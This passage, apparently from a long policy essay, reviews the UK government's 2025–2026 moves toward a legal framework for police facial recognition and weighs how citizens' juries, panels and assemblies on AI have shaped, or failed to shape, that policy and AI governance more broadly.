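On 4 December 2025 the Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, asking how serious a crime should be before the police use such tools, who should authorise them and what a new oversight body should do. It also asked about inferential technologies, which are meant to work out things like a person's emotions, as techUK explained in *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* (2025). Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, said a government that took the consultation seriously would halt police use until it was over, instead of paying for more.

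Many of the replies accepted police use and argued about the rules. In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supported responsible use and wanted data protection law to remain central. Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) proposed an Act with general rules and safeguards, leaving the details to secondary legislation that ministers could update more easily. Webster's *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) called the consultation a once-in-a-generation opportunity and insisted on a "meaningful regulatory regime".

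Others objected that the Home Office had concentrated on law enforcement. William Page of the University of Birmingham, who summarises the argument in *Two cameras, two rules*, wanted the same standards for the police and private users. Researchers on policing and AI made a similar case in PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026). They also wanted to make it an offence to carry out certain activities without meeting the legal requirements, a proposal close to the criminal penalties the Council had proposed. They argued that the regulator should have a continuing public advisory role from the start, to protect the integrity of any process for adopting the technology.

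EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office received 1,261 completed online forms and 588 separate emails. The Home Office said it did not regard these responses as representative of public opinion. The department had promised to respond within 12 weeks but took almost 38. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office announced on 4 November that it would legislate. The bill will cover the police and other public bodies and create an independent oversight body.

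| | The Council, 2021 | Ryder, 2022 | The government's plan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A Biometrics Act, reviewed every year | A new law with binding codes of practice | A law with a statutory code of practice |
| Oversight | An independent regulator that licenses uses | A well-funded specialist regulator and an advisory ethics board | An independent body that monitors compliance and enforces standards |
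| Private companies | Licences, customers' consent and a Biometrics Officer in each company | The same law as public bodies, with more research | A separate code for companies that use the technology against crime |
| Until the law is ready | No large-scale rollout | No live facial recognition in public | Police use continues and grows |

The plan comes closest to meeting the earlier demands on legislation and oversight. The new body will take over and expand existing oversight roles, which should reduce the confusion that both the Council members and Ryder's witnesses complained about. According to EconoTimes, the government also wants systems to be based on sound science and reviewed regularly. Chang had made similar recommendations.

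The plans match the Council's recommendations much less closely on private uses. The law will apply to public bodies when they use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work, and the separate code will apply to businesses trying to prevent or detect crime. As described, neither would cover an employer that analyses applicants' faces, a gym that uses facial recognition to admit members or a school that uses it to take lunch payments. Data protection law still governs all these everyday uses, but the Council had wanted specific rules for them.

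The government did not adopt the suspension. PROBabLE Futures pointed out that it had launched the consultation while announcing an expansion of live facial recognition in policing. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office credits facial recognition with helping the police to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. That figure is evidence that the technology is useful, but it does not affect Ryder's argument that the police should have a clear legal basis before they use it.

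The government also hasn't settled who can go on a watchlist, a question that was central to the Bridges case and worried the Council. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect the police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine. Her expectation doesn't bind the police, though, and the harder cases are those more serious than an unpaid parking fine but less serious than murder.

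On 17 November, Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), including its extension beyond the police and the power for Parliament to add new technologies later. But he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a technology works and is acceptable, how the rules would be enforced on companies, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The answers depend on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament. On 25 November, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, announced in *New inquiry* (2026), which will also consider whether the technology delivers the promised benefits.

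### How much the Council influenced the law

The Council was one of many groups and individuals calling for legislation, and it was not among the first. MPs had asked for a review of the rules in 2019, and that November the Conservative manifesto promised that the police would use biometrics within "a strict legal framework". The Bridges judgment followed in August 2020, seven months before the Council reported. When the government committed to a law, Liberty said it had "long been calling for" one. The former commissioners had also been saying for years that the law was out of date. The government would probably have faced much the same pressure to legislate if the Council had never met.

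The demands more particular to the Council are a better test of its influence. The Home Office's summary of its plan does not include the annual review, the licences or the Biometrics Officers. The plan matches the Council mostly on points that many others had made. Where the plan extends beyond the police, respondents such as Page had just been urging the Home Office to take that step.

The timing also makes a strong effect less likely, because more than four and a half years passed between the Council's report and the consultation, and the party in government changed. Officials may still have absorbed some of the Institute's work through meetings or through the ICO, but there is no public evidence that the Council changed a decision about the bill.

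The Home Office says it developed the plan using the consultation, meetings with interested groups, a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, and a public dialogue with under-represented groups. Its description of this evidence does not mention the Council or Ryder's review. The government's published research on public attitudes does include the Institute's 2019 survey, but as evidence of support for police use.

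## Deliberation on AI since 2023 and the dispute over legitimacy

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where ministers, AI companies and researchers discussed the risks of the most advanced AI models. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public Participation & Research*, there had been little engagement with civil society or the public beforehand. The Institute responded by reviewing existing studies rather than convening a new jury, and it supported a small panel that another organisation ran in London the week of the summit.

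*What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), published on 26 October, reviewed 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative exercises, six sets of interviews or focus groups, and one project in which members of the public helped do the research. Most of the studies were British.

The studies found that people judge each use of AI separately. In a survey by the Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, about nine in ten people saw a benefit in using AI to detect the risk of cancer, but 64% worried that employers would rely on it too heavily when recruiting. Across the studies, people wanted an independent regulator with real powers, a way to appeal against decisions and an explanation of how a system had reached them, even if that made the system less accurate. People who had degrees and felt well informed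 about technology were less likely to see facial recognition as beneficial, which counts against the assumption that the public would welcome a technology if they understood it better.

The agreement between the studies is less persuasive than it looks, because several were the Institute's own, including the Council and the 2021 pandemic juries. The evidence was also thinnest on the summit's main subject, foundation models, which are the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Here Field Reid and colleagues relied on a single qualitative study by a government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

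### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in how data and AI are governed, ran the People's Panel on AI at the AI Fringe, a week of public events alongside the summit. The Mozilla Foundation paid for it together with two research bodies, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery. According to Connected by Data, the Institute sat on the advisory group and funded an independent evaluation. Hopkins Van Mil led the discussions, as it had for the Council.

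The organisers used a lottery to choose 11 people from across England. Over four days the members attended talks at the British Library, questioned experts, tried out generative AI tools and deliberated. They then presented seven recommendations to an audience that included people from Google, techUK and the Institute. As Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, records, they asked for:

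- a global governing body for AI, with citizens among its members
- a UK system of governance that puts citizens "at the heart of decision making"
- efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes and workplaces
- training for people whose work AI changes, perhaps with employers' contributions
- a continuing national conversation, in which the panel itself would carry on
- a shared vision of AI that serves human needs
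- transparency, for example through a "black box flight recorder" that protects companies' secrets but that others can examine when something goes wrong

The panel was glad to hear the summit discuss jobs, elections and comparisons with nuclear and airline safety, but wanted more on climate change, the power of technologists and the harm that social media already does. The Fringe's organisers had wanted to talk about AI's present effects, not only existential risks. The panel cared about both, since it also asked for practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) lists the panel's red lines, which included replacing human judges and jurors.

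Connected by Data and its partners had organised the panel in six weeks. Henrietta Hopkins of Hopkins Van Mil had feared that this was too fast for good deliberation, but afterwards she wanted to use "lightning deliberation" elsewhere. The speed probably did make the panel's recommendations less specific. Council members spent about 30 hours on one family of technologies and made demands as specific as licences and a Biometrics Officer in every company. The panel had four days for the whole of AI, and apart from the training fund and the flight recorder, it asked for little that a government could clearly accept or refuse.

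The panel also had only eleven members, each making up 9% of it, so it could not mirror the country's mix of ages, ethnicities and regions all at once. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, Connected by Data called the group "representative", but conceded that no one group can speak for the entire public and that the members did not agree on everything.

Most members wanted to carry on, and they met monthly on Zoom. Connected by Data had not planned for this, and in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) it promised staff time only until the end of March that year. In the same bulletin, it urged the organisers of future summits to run similar panels. Connected by Data concluded that the public can understand AI "quickly, for relatively little cost, and with meaningful outcomes". Its account of the lessons supports that conclusion mainly with praise from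 people who took part or watched, and links to the evaluation without giving the findings.

### Making good

One panel member had asked whether the organisers should start with what is good for society instead of with the technology. The Institute's next project, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025, did so. In an approach new to the Institute, it worked with community researchers, who knew their own areas and could reach residents whom studies of AI often miss. The Institute ran the project itself, with funding from BRAID, a research programme on responsible AI. The project was part of Public Voices in AI, a collaboration led by several universities and research organisations.

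*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) reports on the 47 people who took part in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. They first discussed what "public good" meant to them, and then how AI might help or harm it. They associated it with fairness, social connection and services that let people live meaningful lives. They accepted that AI matters to the economy, but growth was only one part of their idea of public good. They doubted programmes that begin with AI and then look for social problems to solve, and they wanted more local control over how AI enters their lives.

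Institute staff turned these views into four expectations and developed them with participants at a final workshop. AI should be:

- pro-social and equitable
- relational and ethical, caring for people and communities
- ambitious about the future, including children and later generations
- used considerately, and only where it is necessary and effective

Few ministers or companies would object to the first three. The fourth is more demanding because "only where necessary" would rule out products that are merely convenient or cheap. But it leaves open who decides what is necessary, a problem that a jury with a set question would have had to address.

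O'Keeffe argues, plausibly, that place shapes what people expect from AI. But with about 16 people in each place, the effect of living in Belfast is hard to separate from the effect of who happened to take part. The research also began weeks after the riots that followed the Southport murders of 2024, and those riots may have made community and fairness feel especially urgent.

Public Voices in AI also had a standing panel, convened by Connected by Data rather than the Institute. In an article listed on Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, the panel's members argued ahead of a government spending review that the public should have a voice in decisions about AI. No newer panel convened by the Institute can be found.

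### Proposals for permanent and global assemblies

By 2026 the Institute was supporting a more ambitious idea, the Citizens' Track on AI Governance. More than 50 people joined the first meeting in March, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). A white paper followed on 6 July, to coincide with the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Octavia Field Reid of the Institute wrote it with colleagues from Connected by Data, the University of Sheffield and the Iswe Foundation. The Institute contributed staff time and other in-kind support. The seed money came from the university, the Swiss foreign ministry and two other organisations, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

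The Citizens' Track is a plan for connecting assemblies. Local groups would deliberate about AI in their own communities, and international forums would create "docking points" for the results. Davies describes these in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* as spaces to "hear, consider and engage with" what the groups produce. The groups would be guaranteed a hearing but not a say in the decision. In September the organisers were still designing a toolkit for the local assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI website.

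The University of Sheffield and the Institute launched a case book of more than 80 participatory projects on AI to show that such exercises are feasible. The projects involved over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, an average of about 2,500 per project. Some must have been very large consultations, in which most people cannot have had anything like the Council's 30 hours.

A separate proposal came from a one-day meeting at the Edinburgh Futures Institute in spring 2026, where 99 people from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public recommended that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with permanent funding. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* supports this with a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into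 government decisions about AI. The survey is the Ada Lovelace Institute's only visible connection to the proposal. Many members of the Edinburgh "stakeholder assembly" came from organisations with an interest in AI, so its recommendation does not show that randomly selected citizens would want a permanent assembly.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes furthest. Her August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a global constitution for AI, produced in three stages. First, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should not do, and other models would combine the answers into a draft within months. People would then debate the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly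 that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. No court could enforce the constitution, but Landemore thinks governments would face consequences for flouting it, as they sometimes do with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### Can unelected citizens speak for everyone else?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that giving groups like these the power to decide would make the whole political system less democratic, because it would require what she calls blind deference from everyone else. If a citizens' assembly of 100 people studied facial recognition for months and voted to allow it, other citizens would have to obey a decision by people they did not choose and could not remove, without having been persuaded by their reasons.

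Members' resemblance to the population may not make a jury more legitimate, because people who study a subject and change their minds no longer think like those they resemble. If they never changed their minds, there would be little point in deliberating. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, compares the idea that members are "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people.

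Landemore has long defended assemblies chosen by lot as a form of democratic representation. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, while elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. Other defenders of mini-publics add that Lafont sets an impossible standard, because no law has everyone's full endorsement. People already defer to others on most political questions, and they need not defer blindly to a mini-public if they can see who its members were, what they heard and why they reached their conclusions.

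The defence based on lotteries does not cover the Council, because a recruitment agency selected its members to fill quotas. It fits the People's Panel better. But neither group had any power to decide, so Lafont's objection applies to them only if somebody presents their conclusions as the public's decision. Lafont accepts that mini-publics have other political uses, such as stimulating debate among the wider public. This is compatible with the Institute's founding principle, which makes public involvement necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy.

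The People's Panel wanted more than that, arguing that the country already trusts citizens on juries with decisions that change lives. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the panel wanted citizens to help make the rules. A criminal jury decides whether the evidence proves an offence that Parliament has defined, and the defendant can appeal.

Landemore concedes that a constitution based on an unrepresentative group of chatbot users would have "limited legitimacy". She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This shows that a flawed beginning need not be permanent, but not that the first draft would deserve obedience, and women had to fight for decades to win the vote. People without access to a chatbot would depend on the later assemblies being held, and no government has yet given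 a mandate for them.

### Who sets the question and chooses the experts?

Organisers can influence a mini-public without telling anyone what to think. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) warns that citizens' juries can suffer from groupthink and from an evaluation framework fixed in advance. The Council's members rejected the Institute's question, which showed that participants can resist, but they still relied on speakers the Institute had chosen. *Making good* let people define their own terms, which made its conclusions vaguer.

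Critics also doubt that ordinary people know enough to judge such technical systems. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, replies that residents should decide the objectives, limits and acceptable risks, while experts work out the technical details. That division is sensible, but the Council's accuracy targets required both kinds of decision. The members could judge how many innocent people the police may stop, which is a political question, but they needed an expert to help them turn their answer into an error rate before they set a target of 99%.

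The same paper acknowledges that organised interests can capture participatory bodies and that local deliberation can reproduce existing exclusions. It recommends explicit rules and support for participants. It also argues that cities should compare the cost of participation with the cost of a harmful system that the public rejects, and spend more on participation where the risk is higher. This argument is stronger for a citywide camera network than for a minor office tool.

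### Consulting people and then ignoring them

Participation-washing can happen even when an institution pays for a fair process, if it praises the participants and then does what it had already planned. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, quotes a warning about participation that rests on "manufactured consent". The danger is greatest when an institution uses the exercise to claim public support it doesn't have.

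*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) tries to explain why this continues after years of criticism. It argues that institutions have become very good at documenting what communities say without letting it limit their power. They record people's views in a form that suits their procedures and lose whatever does not fit. Something similar happened to the Council, even without a powerful institution involved, when the Institute condensed the members' statements and left out the prison sentences. The Institute says that evidence from the Council has informed and influenced the UK's lapsed data protection bill and the EU's AI Act, but its page does not name a provision in either.

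A duty to respond is a compromise between letting governments ignore the results and making them binding, which would run into Lafont's objection. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) illustrates it with an imaginary UK assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery, who deliberate for 60 hours about the risks of AI persuasion. The government commits in advance to answer their main recommendations in public. Ministers could still reject the recommendations, and voters could hold them responsible for doing so, but they could not simply ignore the report.

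Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has built a version of this into a process for testing particular government tools. The Institute is not named among those involved. In May and June 2025, 144 people took part in 18 workshops, half of them online and the rest in Manchester, Newcastle and London. They assessed Consult, an AI tool the government developed to analyse replies to public consultations. An independent expert first helped identify the tool's risks, and the organisers made short videos explaining them. Participants answered polls before and after discussing the risks and possible safeguards in small groups. According to Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process*, the results go on an "advisory label", with a report in which the tool's developers respond and say what they plan to do.

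Nesta's process avoids two weaknesses of the Council, because it counts participants' answers and requires a named team to reply to them about a tool the team can still change. But the label is only advisory, and the question is narrow enough to raise Hintz and colleagues' worry about merely legitimising a decision. People who are asked which safeguards Consult needs may never discuss whether the government should use AI to read their consultation responses at all, although Nesta does ask how they feel about the tool overall. Nesta also presents the process partly as a way to overcome public distrust, so a critic could reasonably ask whether Nesta would publicise a damning label as eagerly as a favourable one.

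### Comfort is not consent

In a survey commissioned by the ICO, 63% of people said they were comfortable with police use of facial recognition. The Council wanted no large-scale rollout until there were laws. The survey result does not show that the Council was out of step with the public, because the Council was considering what should happen before anyone deploys the technology widely. It did not measure how many people in the country agreed.

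Someone can easily hold both views, just as many respondents to the Institute's 2019 survey wanted both police use and limits on it. Council members had also spent far longer on the subject, and the Institute had given extra places to groups at greater risk from biometrics. Even if both exercises had asked the same question, the answers could have differed because of what the members learned or who they were. Polling the same people before and after deliberation, as Nesta does, at least shows whether their views changed.

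Neither result gives the police permission. Ryder valued citizens' juries as evidence, but warned public authorities against using purported public consent to justify intruding on people's rights. Neither the 63% nor the 50 members of the Council can consent on behalf of a passer-by whom the camera wrongly matches to a suspect. If anything, a favourable verdict from a jury would be easier to misuse than a survey, because officials could also say that the jury's members had heard all the evidence.
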